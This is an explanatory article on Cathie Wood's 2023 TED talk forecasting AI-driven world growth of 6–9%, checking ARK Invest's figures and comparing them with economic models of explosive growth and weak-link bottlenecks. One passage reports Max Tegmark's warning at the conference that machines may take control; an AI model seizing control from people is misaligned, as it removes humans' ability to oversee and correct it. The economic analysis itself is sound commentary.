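# Cathie Wood's TED talk "Why AI will spark exponential economic growth"

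## What did Cathie Wood predict in the talk, and when?

In *Why AI Will Spark Exponential Economic Growth*, a TED talk from October 2023, the American investor Cathie Wood predicted that artificial intelligence and four other technologies would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 6–9%. The other four are robotics, energy storage, blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies) and multiomic sequencing (reading DNA and other biological molecules at scale). She also forecast falling prices, a driverless-taxi business with yearly revenue of up to $10 trillion, and a fifteenfold rise in the market value of what she calls disruptive innovation.

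Wood founded ARK Investment Management (ARK Invest) and registered it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in January 2014. Before that, according to ARK Funds, the firm's website for American investors, she spent 18 years at Jennison Associates, co-founded a hedge fund, and then worked for twelve years at AllianceBernstein, where she managed over $5 billion. ARK runs exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that anyone can buy on a stock exchange. It managed about $13.9 billion at the time of the talk, according to Equibles' *ARK Investment Management LLC*, a profile based on regulatory filings. ARK's funds hold the kinds of company the talk recommends, so Wood has a commercial interest in the forecast. In *ARK’s Cathie Wood predicts these innovations will soar 40% in value*, the Fortune reporter Hetzner (2023) credited her with an early and accurate prediction of Tesla's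 share price, but noted that each of her eight funds lost between a third and two-thirds of its value in 2022.

TED (2023) announced in a press release on 28 September that Wood would speak at TED AI 2023, with talks scheduled for 17 October at the Herbst Theater in San Francisco. TED's website lists her recording, which runs 14 minutes and 37 seconds, under that event and dates its publication to December 2023. The podcast TED Talks Daily released the talk (Wood, 2023) on 18 December. A forecast for "the next 5 to 10 years" therefore runs from October, about two months before the talk was published.

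When Wood spoke in autumn 2023, ChatGPT was less than a year old and borrowing was expensive. On 20 September the Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank, had held its main interest rate at 5.25–5.5% and described inflation as still elevated; its goal was 2%. The rate had been close to zero in March 2022 and was now at its highest since March 2001, according to the data firm Haver Analytics. US consumer prices had risen 3.7% in the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2023), published five days before the talk. High interest rates tend to lower share prices most for companies whose profits lie far in the future. ARK likes to buy such companies, which may be why Wood spends so long on the Federal Reserve in a talk about technology.

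### The economic terms

Real GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in the value of goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in output. At a steady rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about 23 years at 3%, 12 at 6% and 8 at 9%. After a decade, an economy is about a third larger if it grows at 3% a year, and nearly two and a half times its original size if it grows at 9%.

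Wood used the "exponential" in her title loosely, to mean rapid growth that lasts. Mathematically, growth at any steady percentage is exponential, including the 2–3% of recent decades, so the word does not distinguish her forecast from the status quo. She recalled that when she started out in the 1980s, investors assumed a fast-growing company would soon slow to the pace of the economy, until Amazon and its peers persuaded them otherwise.

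An economy can grow because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Wood expected much of the acceleration in growth to come from higher output per hour, or productivity. She reasoned that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that, like electricity, it is used in most industries and makes further inventions possible. The computer scientist Andrew Ng also compared AI to electricity at the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit 2023* (2023), remarking that it is hard to say what electricity is good for because it is useful for so many things.

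### The argument, step by step

Wood began by saying that five "innovation platforms", ARK's name for its technology groups, are developing at once for the first time. The nearest precedent she offered was the early 1900s, which had three: the telephone, electricity and the automobile. Both counts depend on how the technologies are grouped. Hetzner reports that ARK had sorted 14 separate technologies into its five groups, whereas the historical list consists of three single inventions and omits others of the period, such as radio and the aeroplane. Wood's argument relies more on convergence than on the count. Convergence is ARK's claim that progress on one innovation platform speeds up the others, with AI as the main catalyst.

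As evidence that AI is moving fast, Wood cited a figure from Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, and his team that the cost of training an AI system is falling by 70% a year. She said that progress that used to take two years under Moore's law now takes six months. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Her 70% figure roughly supports this, since a cost falling at that rate halves in ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.3 = 0.58 years, or about seven months.

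The 70% figure also matches the data ARK gave for it. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Monday Mini* (2023), a podcast episode from July, put the cost of training a model to the standard of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. The cost therefore fell by 69% a year, though this rate comes from only two data points. It also applies only to reaching a fixed standard, and the cost of training the newest and largest models can rise at the same time. ARK expected the decline to continue at the same pace through 2030. If it did, training a model to GPT-3's standard would then cost about $30.

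Wood's one worked example of convergence was robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. She calls the business "autonomous taxi platforms". It combines robotics (the car is a robot), energy storage (it is electric) and AI (which drives it). She predicted that revenue would grow from essentially nothing to $8–10 trillion within 5 to 10 years, when world GDP was not much more than $100 trillion. The companies running the platforms would keep half of that revenue, $4–5 trillion, and would be worth $20–50 trillion, or five to ten times what they keep. This does not mean that robotaxis would make the world economy 8–10% larger, because much of the fare money would presumably come from what people now spend on cars, fuel and ordinary taxis.

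Wood then turned to the whole economy. She said that roughly a billion knowledge workers together earn about $32 trillion a year, and she expected them to become four times as productive. Her main forecast, which she acknowledged "sounds crazy," was that real GDP growth around the world would accelerate from 2–3% to 6–9%.

She did not show how the fourfold gain leads to the growth rate, but a rough calculation is possible. If these workers' output is valued at their present pay, quadrupling it would add $96 trillion a year, nearly as much as the world economy produced in 2023. If that took ten years and nothing else grew, world output would rise by about 7% a year, which is within her range. If it took only until 2030, the rate would be about 10%. This calculation assumes that customers want four times as much software, legal advice and accounting at today's prices, but Wood herself expected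 prices to fall.

Wood supported her 6–9% forecast by saying that, historically, new technology tends to set off sudden jumps in growth, very often to between three and five times the previous rate. Starting from 2–3%, that would mean growth of 6–9% at the low end and 10–15% at the high end, so her forecast was cautious by her own rule. But the forecast depends entirely on that rule, and she named no country, period or data set in which growth had jumped by that much.

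Wood reasoned that the gains from higher productivity can go to company profits, employees' wages, or customers through lower prices. She thought all three would probably benefit, and concluded that the economy was heading into a "highly deflationary period" of falling prices. She therefore thought the Federal Reserve was making a mistake by reacting to lagging indicators as though the 1970s had come back. In her view, the recent inflation came from a supply-chain shock that was already unwinding, and growth that comes from productivity pushes inflation down. Her argument mixes a claim about the aftermath of the pandemic with a long-run claim about technology. The pandemic claim could prove right or wrong within a year or two, with or without AI, so a quick fall in inflation after 2023 would be little help in judging the long-run claim.

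Wood's last large number was for the stock market value of disruptive innovation. She put it at about $13 trillion, a little more than 10% of the value of all shares in public and private companies, and predicted that it would pass $200 trillion, growing at a compound rate of 40% a year. At that rate, the increase would take 8.1 years. The figures came from ARK's annual report *Big Ideas 2023*, published nine months earlier, which gave 2030 as the date, according to Hetzner.

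This 40% forecast is for the value of disruptive innovation, and it is far bolder than the forecast of 6–9% growth for the economy. Eight years of growth at 6–9% would multiply world output by between 1.6 and 2, while Wood predicts that disruptive innovation will multiply in value by 15. On Wood's figures, all the world's shares were worth a little under $130 trillion. If that total grew in step with the economy, it would reach roughly $210–260 trillion after eight years, and disruptive innovation would have to account for at least three-quarters of it. So even if the growth forecast came true in full, the market forecast could still fail unless investors also abandoned most other companies or paid much more for each dollar of output.

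Wood expected disruptive innovation to bring a good deal of creative destruction, the economist's term for new products ruining the firms that make the old ones. She predicted that robotaxis would transform transport, and that AI, combined with sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would transform health care. Blockchain would transform finance and create a new kind of digital property. Unlike most investors, she did not expect today's technology giants to be the main beneficiaries, though she thought some might be. Most of the ten largest technology companies of 20 or 30 years ago are no longer in the top ten, with Microsoft as the big exception.

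### Which predictions carry a date

Wood gave a time span on stage for only one of these forecasts, the one about robotaxis. ARK's other material from 2023 gives some of the missing dates.

| Prediction | Date in the talk | Date elsewhere in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI training costs fall 70% a year | No end date | Through 2030 (ARK Invest) |
| Robotaxi revenue of $8–10 trillion | 5–10 years, so 2028 to 2033 | – |
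| Knowledge workers four times as productive | None | 2030 (ARK Invest) |
| World growth of 6–9% a year | None | – |
| Falling prices | None | – |
| Disruptive innovation worth over $200 trillion | None, but 40% a year implies about eight years | 2030 (Hetzner) |

Wood's headline forecast is among the hardest to test because she did not say in which year growth would reach 6% or how long it would stay there. She said she was excited about the next five to ten years, so it seems fair to judge the forecast over that period, but a defender could always ask for more time.

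She also left out AI safety, which many of the other speakers discussed. Wood spoke at the first TED conference devoted solely to AI, according to Ars Technica's *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we've created "the new electricity"* (2023). Dücker (2024), in *Insights from TED's first AI conference*, recalled that the debate over AI safety ran through many of its 30-odd talks. The cardiologist Eric Topol described two of them in *The TED AI Conference*. The physicist Max Tegmark warned that people should expect machines to take control. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, stood by an old forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 of AI that can do every cognitive task people can, and said he would slow things down if he had a magic wand. The only danger from AI that Wood mentioned was to established companies and their shareholders, and her advice was to "get on the right side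 of change". She did not mention that knowledge workers might lose their jobs, and spoke of employees only to say that their wages would probably rise.

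## How does ARK arrive at growth of about 7%?

Wood gave a range of 6–9% on stage, and ARK soon published a figure near the low end. According to ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), published that January, global real GDP growth could accelerate from an average of 3% over the past 125 years to more than 7% over the next seven years. Two years later, in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, ARK's chief futurist, Winton (2026), forecast 7.3% growth in 2030, while the International Monetary Fund expected 3.1%.

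ARK's growth forecast has stayed close to 7% a year, but its start has moved later. Growth of 7% a year from 2024 to 2030 would make the world economy 61% larger than in 2023. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, a recorded talk about the 2026 report, Winton expected growth to average above 7% only in the second half of the decade. If the economy grew by the usual 3% in both 2024 and 2025, then by 7% a year for five years, it would be 49% larger in 2030 than in 2023. Reaching 61% would take growth of 8.6% a year over those five years.

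The 2026 report also projects that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by about 9% a year to 2030. With real growth a little above 7%, that implies inflation of somewhat less than 2% a year. That is low, but Wood predicted in the talk that prices would fall.

ARK defends its forecast with evidence that costs are falling, the long history of world growth, and estimates of how much individual technologies could add to growth.

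### Falling costs

Wright's law is the observation that a product's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the cost falls by a fraction *r* with each doubling, then after *n* doublings it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ times the original cost. Unlike Moore's law, which describes progress over time, Wright's law describes progress per unit made. Wood said on the New York Stock Exchange's podcast Inside the ICE House, in about 2021, that ARK looks for technologies that follow Wright's law.

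Suppose manufacturers have built 100,000 robots in total and the latest one cost $40,000. If *r* is 50%, a robot will cost $20,000 when the total reaches 200,000, $10,000 at 400,000 and $5,000 at 800,000. Each doubling requires as many new robots as manufacturers built before it, so the speed of the decline depends on sales. A robot will cost $5,000 after three years if the total doubles every year, but only after fifteen years if it doubles every five.

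In May 2026, Wood gave ARK's current rates of cost decline on the Milken Institute's panel about financial bubbles, *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*. The cost of industrial robots falls by 50% per doubling, and the cost of reading a whole human genome by 40%. She gave 54% for AI hardware and software combined, measured by data per unit of computing power. She also said the cost of training AI was down 75% and the cost of running it down by up to 95%, presumably per year. Her figure for training was 50–65% a year in the podcast and 70% in the TED talk, so ARK thinks the decline has steepened.

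The journalist Sebastian Mallaby objected on the panel that AI companies' capital spending is "off the charts", which doesn't look like falling costs. Wood replied that she meant the cost per unit. They can both be right, because total spending rises whenever the number of units grows faster than the unit cost falls. The difference matters for the growth forecast because a product's weight in GDP depends on how much people spend on it. At ARK's 54% rate for AI, each doubling involves twice as many units as the one before at 46% of the unit cost, so it costs 8% less in total. Spending on AI would therefore shrink over time unless the doublings came faster and faster.

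Even a steep fall in costs does not produce economic growth unless customers respond to lower prices by buying much more. The technology analyst Benedict Evans gave the panel the example of mobile networks, where falling costs did little for the operators. Traffic has grown many thousands of times and operators have kept investing 15–20% of their revenue, yet most of their share prices are no higher than 25 years ago. World economic growth did not rise sharply either, even though mobile data became vastly cheaper.

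Austan Goolsbee, a Federal Reserve policymaker, doubted that the cost curves would continue. He asked how much of AI's recent progress came from better algorithms, and how much from enormous investment in computing power and data, where he expects diminishing returns. He recalled that fifteen years ago many people predicted driverless cars would put every professional driver in the United States out of work within five years. They had extrapolated a rate of improvement that did not last. Wood answered that innovation happens "slowly, slowly, and then all at once", and that transport has now reached the second stage. That may be true of driverless cars, but ARK's forecast is for a specific date, and Wood's answer gives no way to predict when a technology will reach that stage.

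### Two thousand years of growth

ARK Invest's February 2024 newsletter, *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth, & More*, gives the historical argument. It uses the number of years an economy takes to grow tenfold, called the tenfold time here. At a steady growth rate *g*, the tenfold time is ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + *g*). The first three columns below come from the newsletter, and the other two are calculated from them.

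| Period | Technologies | Tenfold time (years) | Growth per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1000 | Waterwheel, concrete | 16,500 | 0.014% | – |
| To 1500 | Heavy plough | 1,600 | 0.14% | 10 times |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution | Steam engine | 720 | 0.3% | 2.2 times |
| Second industrial revolution | Combustion engine, telephone, electricity, railway | 150 | 1.5% | 4.8 times |
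| Late 20th and early 21st century | Computer chip, personal computer, internet | 65 | 3.6% | 2.3 times |
| ARK's forecast to 2030 | The five innovation platforms | About 30 | 8% | 2.2 times |

ARK rounded generously in the last row. At 7% annual growth, the economy takes 34 years to grow tenfold, a speed-up of 1.9 times.

Only one of the four past speed-ups in the table falls within Wood's range of three to five times. Their geometric mean is 4, which is within the range, but it drops to 2.9 without the first speed-up, which relies on guesses about output in the first millennium. The forecast requires growth only to double, so it could still hold even if Wood's range is too high.

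Wood told the history differently in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview*. Growth averaged 0.6% a year in the 400 years before 1900 and 3% in the 125 years since, a fivefold jump. She called going from 3% to 7% conservative by comparison. But the size of the jump depends on which periods one compares. The newsletter splits the same rise into two steps, with the second in the later 20th century, so the rise took generations, while ARK expects the next step within a few years.

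Growth has sped up in every period on ARK's list, but the consensus forecast is that it will slow to 2.6% a year, a rate at which the economy would take roughly 90 years to grow tenfold. ARK compares this to expecting a new dark age. That is an exaggeration, since 2.6% would still be faster than growth in almost all of history, but forecasters who expect a slowdown should be able to explain why the pattern has ended.

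The series is much weaker as evidence that growth will speed up by 2030. The horizontal axis of ARK's chart shows the years left until 2050 on a logarithmic scale, and the historical points lie close to a straight line. If the tenfold times are also on a logarithmic scale, as their enormous range suggests, the line has the formula *T* = *a* × (2050 − *t*)ᵇ, where *T* is the tenfold time in year *t* and *a* and *b* are constants. *T* reaches zero in 2050, so growth becomes infinite. Because of this choice of axis, extending the line will always give rapid acceleration before 2050.

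ARK admits in the newsletter that the axis "is doing a lot of the work" and that slight changes to it could shift the date of the acceleration. It chose 2050 because that year gave the best fit. A close fit is not hard to find when the year, the slope and the height of the line can all vary and there are only five historical points to match. The chart in the 2026 report counts down to 2030 instead.

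ARK has also tried to measure how much each technology contributed to past growth. Winton (2019), in *Disruptive Innovation*, surveyed academic papers on general-purpose technologies and scored each technology from 1 to 10 by how many of the papers counted it as general-purpose. Steam and electricity got 10, and the internet got 6. He multiplied each score by a standard 35-year curve of rising and falling productivity gains and added up the results. For current technologies he had to guess what future historians would think, and he gave blockchain a 7 and neural networks, the basis of modern AI, a 6. By this estimate, productivity gains would peak around 2028, three times as high as in any earlier wave.

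The number of economists who call something a general-purpose technology is a poor measure of how much it adds to growth. Winton himself listed several other weaknesses, including his use of the same curve for every technology. For *Big Ideas 2024*, ARK had the language model GPT-4 score the technologies, and adjusted the scores to match the technologies whose economic effects researchers had measured. ARK's estimate was lower by then. Forrester (2024), in *Study*, quotes ARK as saying that by 2030 the yearly effect would be roughly double that of the technologies behind the second industrial revolution.

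Winton's 2019 paper also contains one of the better arguments against a quick acceleration. Electricity held the economy back for more than a decade before it caused a surge in productivity in the 1920s. Factory owners at first replaced their central steam engine with a central electric motor and left the machines crowded around the same driveshaft. The large gains came only when companies built factories designed for electric power. Winton replied that people adopt new technologies faster than in the past. That may well be true, but his own scheme allows about seven years for the investment phase alone, and ARK's 2026 report describes an investment boom that is still growing.

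### Adding up the technologies

ARK said it was comfortable with its forecast, despite the problem with the axis, because a few of the 14 technologies it had modelled could produce the acceleration by themselves. Robotaxis and adaptive robots (which can work alongside people and adjust to their surroundings) could supply almost all of it. The newsletter mentions AI software only afterwards, with blockchains and multiomics, which could also be transformational but whose effects economic statistics might miss.

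In the newsletter, most of the measured growth comes from machines that drive and lift things. The title of Wood's talk obscures this by crediting AI. The title is defensible, since robotaxis and robots run on AI, but a listener in December 2023 would probably have thought of ChatGPT, and Wood encouraged that with her forecast for knowledge workers. If AI greatly improved office work but robots disappointed, the forecast as ARK built it would fail.

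In the 2026 report, Winton gives four ways in which new technology raises GDP, using robotaxis as the example:

- **More investment.** Companies have to buy the cars.
- **Higher returns on investment.** Each car covers eight times the distance.
- **Unpaid work becomes paid.** People buy rides and stop driving themselves. Winton values Americans' unpaid driving at more than $4 trillion a year.
- **Freed time.** Passengers can work or relax on the way.

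Winton estimates that the extra investment could by itself add 1.9 percentage points to yearly growth. Wood expects capital spending on technology to reach 12% of GDP, up from what she sees as about 3–4% today. That is similar to the level during the car boom, while railway spending peaked at 5–6%. A rise from 4% to 12% over five years would add about 1.8 points a year if all other spending stayed the same, which is consistent with Winton's estimate. This boost would end once the share levelled off at 12%, and further growth would have to come from the returns on the investment.

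It is also doubtful that other spending would stay the same. Winton says the large technology companies had been holding the money in cash, which explains who will pay but not where construction workers and electricity will come from. ARK previously assumed, in both the 2019 paper and the 2024 report, that a new technology slows growth while companies are investing in it.

Winton's most detailed example is a humanoid robot in an American home. The average homeowner's household pays $2,600 a year for cleaners, repairs and other upkeep, and does another $65,000 worth of such work itself, valued at average wages. GDP includes only the $2,600. With a robot in the house, Winton calculates, GDP would include about $62,000:

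| What GDP would count | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| The robot's price, divided over five years | 20,000 |
| Running the robot for work the household used to pay for | 3,600 |
| Running the robot for work that nobody used to do | 7,100 |
| Extra paid work by the household, using half the freed time | 31,000 |

In the recorded talk, Winton called this an increase of "more than 30-fold". The figures he read out give about 23-fold, and those in the report give 24-fold.

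Robots in all 90 million owner-occupied homes would add roughly $6 trillion, or 20% of US GDP. Winton also estimates that if 80% of US households got a robot within five years, growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. The arithmetic works if he means 80% of owner-occupied homes, because 72 million robots at $62,000 each come to about 15% of GDP, or 2.8 percentage points a year over the five years.

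Half of the $62,000 comes from assuming that people will spend half their freed time doing paid work. At a wage of $35 an hour, $65,000 of housework is about 36 hours a week, so each household would take on another 18 hours of paid work a week. Across 90 million homes, that equals about 40 million new full-time jobs. Many homeowners are retired, and the others would be looking for extra work just as robots and AI were becoming able to do more of it. Winton himself said robotaxi passengers could work during the ride but would probably watch Netflix. Without the extra paid work, the robot's contribution falls to about $31,000.

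The $20,000 a year for the robot is also doubtful, because it is what Winton thinks people would be willing to pay, while GDP counts what they actually pay. Fortune (2026) reports that the Norwegian company 1X already rents out a household robot for $499 a month, or about $6,000 a year. Counting the full $20,000 also conflicts with ARK's argument that Wright's law will make robots cheap. If it does, families will pay less than they would be willing to, and much of the benefit will not appear as spending.

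Adoption on this scale would also need a production boom that other forecasters do not expect. According to Fortune, Bank of America projects that shipments of humanoid robots will grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. At a steady growth rate, manufacturers would ship about 2.4 million over those five years. Even if all of them went to American homes, they would reach only about 3% of the 72 million. Winton does not say when his five years begin, and he expects the main investment in humanoids to come in the 2030s. If adoption comes that late, household robots cannot contribute much to growth of 7.3% in 2030. They would also raise growth only until most homes had one. Growth would then drop back to 2–3% unless another technology had a similar effect.

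A more basic problem is that GDP rises when housework becomes paid, even if no more of it gets done. If two neighbours stopped cleaning their own houses and paid each other $65,000 a year to do it, GDP would rise by $130,000 and the houses would be no cleaner. In the robot example, too, most of the work already gets done. The household gains free time and gets a few extra chores done, minus the cost of the robot, and that could be worth having. But it does not become 24 times better off, and GDP growth of 20% from this source would not make a country 20% richer.

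ARK answers that GDP also leaves out some benefits. Winton mentions extra leisure, a better-organised home and perhaps better health, and the newsletter makes the same point about AI software. This is a good reason not to judge AI by GDP alone, and people may gain more from AI than the statistics show. But Wood and ARK forecast real GDP growth, and benefits that GDP leaves out do not count towards the 7%.

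## How does the forecast compare with arguments for explosive growth?

Some economists and AI researchers think the world economy could grow much faster than the 6–9% a year Wood forecasts. Explosive growth is about ten times faster than today's, and researchers often set the threshold at 30% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about ten years at 7%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) measures the 30% against the highest output of any earlier year, so a quick rebound from a disaster does not count.

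The idea of explosive growth began with economic history. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson divided the past into three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry) and estimated that each was roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century and double the economy in days. A year later he suggested a cause. In his model, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, machines at first take only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, and eventually take most jobs. Growth then rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40%.

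In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gave it a 30% chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

### How AI could make growth explosive

An economy can spend its output on more machines but not on more people, so each additional machine adds less than the last. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this limit. Companies could buy AI workers as they now buy machines, and the extra output would pay for still more of them. Some would do research, which would make all the others more productive.

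Erdil and Besiroglu write this as *Y* = *AK*ᵝ, where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If β is 1, doubling *K* doubles output. Research improves technology, but ideas get harder to find. US data suggest that 1% more research eventually raises *A* by only about 0.32%. Growth keeps accelerating if β plus 0.32 is more than 1, so β has to exceed 0.68. This means that doubling the machines and AI workers must raise output by at least 60%, which is a modest requirement.

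Growth could become explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI equal to one worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a common estimate of the brain's computing power. In their model, growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy invests at least 20% of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. But if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest everything it produces to grow that fast. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so falling prices would offset the extra computing in a little over eight years. The $15,000 also leaves out robot bodies, which many jobs would need.

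The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. They think automating research would speed up growth further but might not be enough on its own.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They expect, for example, that the economic and military rewards of AI would make lasting worldwide restrictions very hard to maintain. They also doubt that an energy shortage would prevent explosive growth, because the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. They take more seriously the possibility that physical work will be slow to automate. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years would not be explosive, because growth would average only 12% a year.

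Several obstacles can together pose a substantial risk even if each is unlikely. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all the work people do. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low but warn against high confidence, because the argument applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

### Less growth, but sooner

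Wood predicts far less growth and expects it decades earlier. Her forecast, due by 2033 at the latest, relies on falling costs across five technologies and does not require AI to replace human labour in general. In ARK's worked examples, robots take over driving and housework, but they don't build more robots or do research, so the growth they bring is not self-reinforcing.

Either forecast could therefore be wrong without the other being wrong. If the world economy were still growing by 3% a year in 2033, Wood's forecast would be wrong, but this would not affect Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, which is about AI that can do nearly everything.

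Wood's forecast requires less of AI, but it is more vulnerable to one of the nine objections, that earlier technologies did not speed up growth. Electricity, cars and computers changed how people live, yet growth in the United States and other rich countries stayed at about 2% per person. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is a good reason to doubt that a new technology will transform growth. They say that even working fusion reactors would not make growth explosive. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because labour is the one major input that an economy cannot buy more of. Wood cannot rely on that exception, and two of her three historical precedents, electricity and the automobile, are among the technologies that did not speed up growth. In her defence, she only needs growth to double or triple, and ARK's data on how long the economy took to grow tenfold do show increases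 of that size, though they took generations.

Wood and the theorists of explosive growth both argue that growth has jumped before and could do so again. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) examines the best-known case. British output per person grew by 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, about fifteen times as fast. But at the start of the Industrial Revolution, growth varied so much that single years at ten times the long-run average were fairly common, and such years are much rarer today. Clancy calculates that an acceleration as large as the Industrial Revolution's, relative to the usual year-to-year variation, would now bring growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

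That is far below 30% and well below Wood's range. Yearly variation may not be the right measure, since much of it in a farming economy came from good and bad harvests, and the weather does not obviously limit how far technology can raise long-run growth. Still, Clancy gives a good reason not to assume that growth can rise by the same multiple from 2% as it did from almost nothing.

### Weak links

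Many economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links, which limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. The paper's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, neither of which software could do even if it were free.

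The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when it becomes cheaper. Suppose the relative price of knowledge work falls by 1%. If people then use 1% more of it relative to everything else, the elasticity is 1, and knowledge work keeps the same share of total spending. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and knowledge work's share shrinks. Further improvements then matter less and less because they affect a smaller part of the economy.

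The effect on total output depends heavily on this elasticity, σ, as a calculation with Wood's own numbers shows. Suppose that knowledge work, which is about 32% of world output going by her figure for pay, becomes four times as productive over ten years and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by (0.68 + 0.32 × 4^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)). If σ is one half, this is 1 ÷ (0.68 + 0.32/4), or 1.32. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes 4^0.32, or 1.56.

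| Elasticity | Rise in world output | Extra growth per year | Knowledge work's share of output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (extra work is worth as much as today's) | 96% | 7.0 points | 65% |
| 1 (shares stay constant) | 56% | 4.5 points | 32% |
| One half (weak links) | 32% | 2.8 points | 11% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's value) | 17% | 1.6 points | 2% |

If the economy would otherwise grow by 2–3% a year, an elasticity of 1 gives total growth of 6.5–7.5%, which is within Wood's range. An elasticity of one half gives 4.8–5.8%, just short of it. These totals are slightly too high, because ordinary growth already includes some improvement in knowledge work. Growth could therefore still reach Wood's range with mild bottlenecks, but with strong ones, robots and robotaxis would have to add a lot to it.

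In every row, the gain is a one-time rise in the level of output. After ten years the economy is larger, but growth returns to its old rate unless knowledge workers keep getting more productive. With an elasticity of one half, even infinitely productive knowledge workers would raise output by only 47%.

The calculation also casts doubt on Wood's expectation that wages would probably rise. With an elasticity of one half, knowledge workers would together earn about $14 trillion a year instead of $32 trillion, despite producing four times as much. Many would presumably look for other work. If they could move freely and do the other jobs equally well, world output would rise by 42% instead of 32%.

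Jones and Tonetti do a similar calculation for the United States, where they put cognitive work at a third of GDP. With their elasticity of 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise GDP by just 18%.

They then simulate an economy in which machines take over more tasks every year, including tasks in research. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so handing a task to a machine makes it improve faster from then on. In the simulation, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. The results depend heavily on how fast machines improve:

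- **As in American business since 1950.** Growth in US income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.
- **As in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Only the computer scenario reaches Wood's range by 2030, and Jones and Tonetti regard it as an extreme case. That simulation also starts from a high growth rate, 4.2% in 2020, which is about twice the real trend.

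Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are shaky, though. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in American business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Weak links also matter much less once few of them remain. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if machines did 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people and other resources moved to the remaining 10%, output would rise 100-fold even with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. Whether growth was explosive would depend on how long that rise took.

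Speed is also central to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models two feedback loops: progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output heads towards infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

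The loop between fields of research resembles what ARK calls convergence, and is probably the best theoretical support for Wood's view that technologies accelerate one another. But her example, the robotaxi, only combines technologies. In the model, the loop starts only if AI does the research.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that growth towards infinity is harder than such models imply. Each generation of AI needs time to develop the next. AI's abilities can approach infinity by a fixed date only if that time shrinks towards zero, and at some point it will probably stop shrinking. Ord accepts that progress could still be faster than exponential, so the argument is stronger against a literal singularity than against very rapid growth.

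### What economists expect, and what they bet

Many AI optimists doubt that growth will reach double digits soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and agree that explosive growth is possible in theory. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on whatever machines had made cheap. Moll and Imas add that growth of 4.7% a year would double incomes in 15 years. At 7%, incomes would nearly triple.

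By contrast, Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Wood's forecast falls between these views. It covers the whole world, where growth is usually faster than in advanced economies, so it is a little closer to Moll and Imas's baseline than it looks.

Most forecasters expect less growth than any of them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2% in typical medium-run forecasts from government and the private sector.

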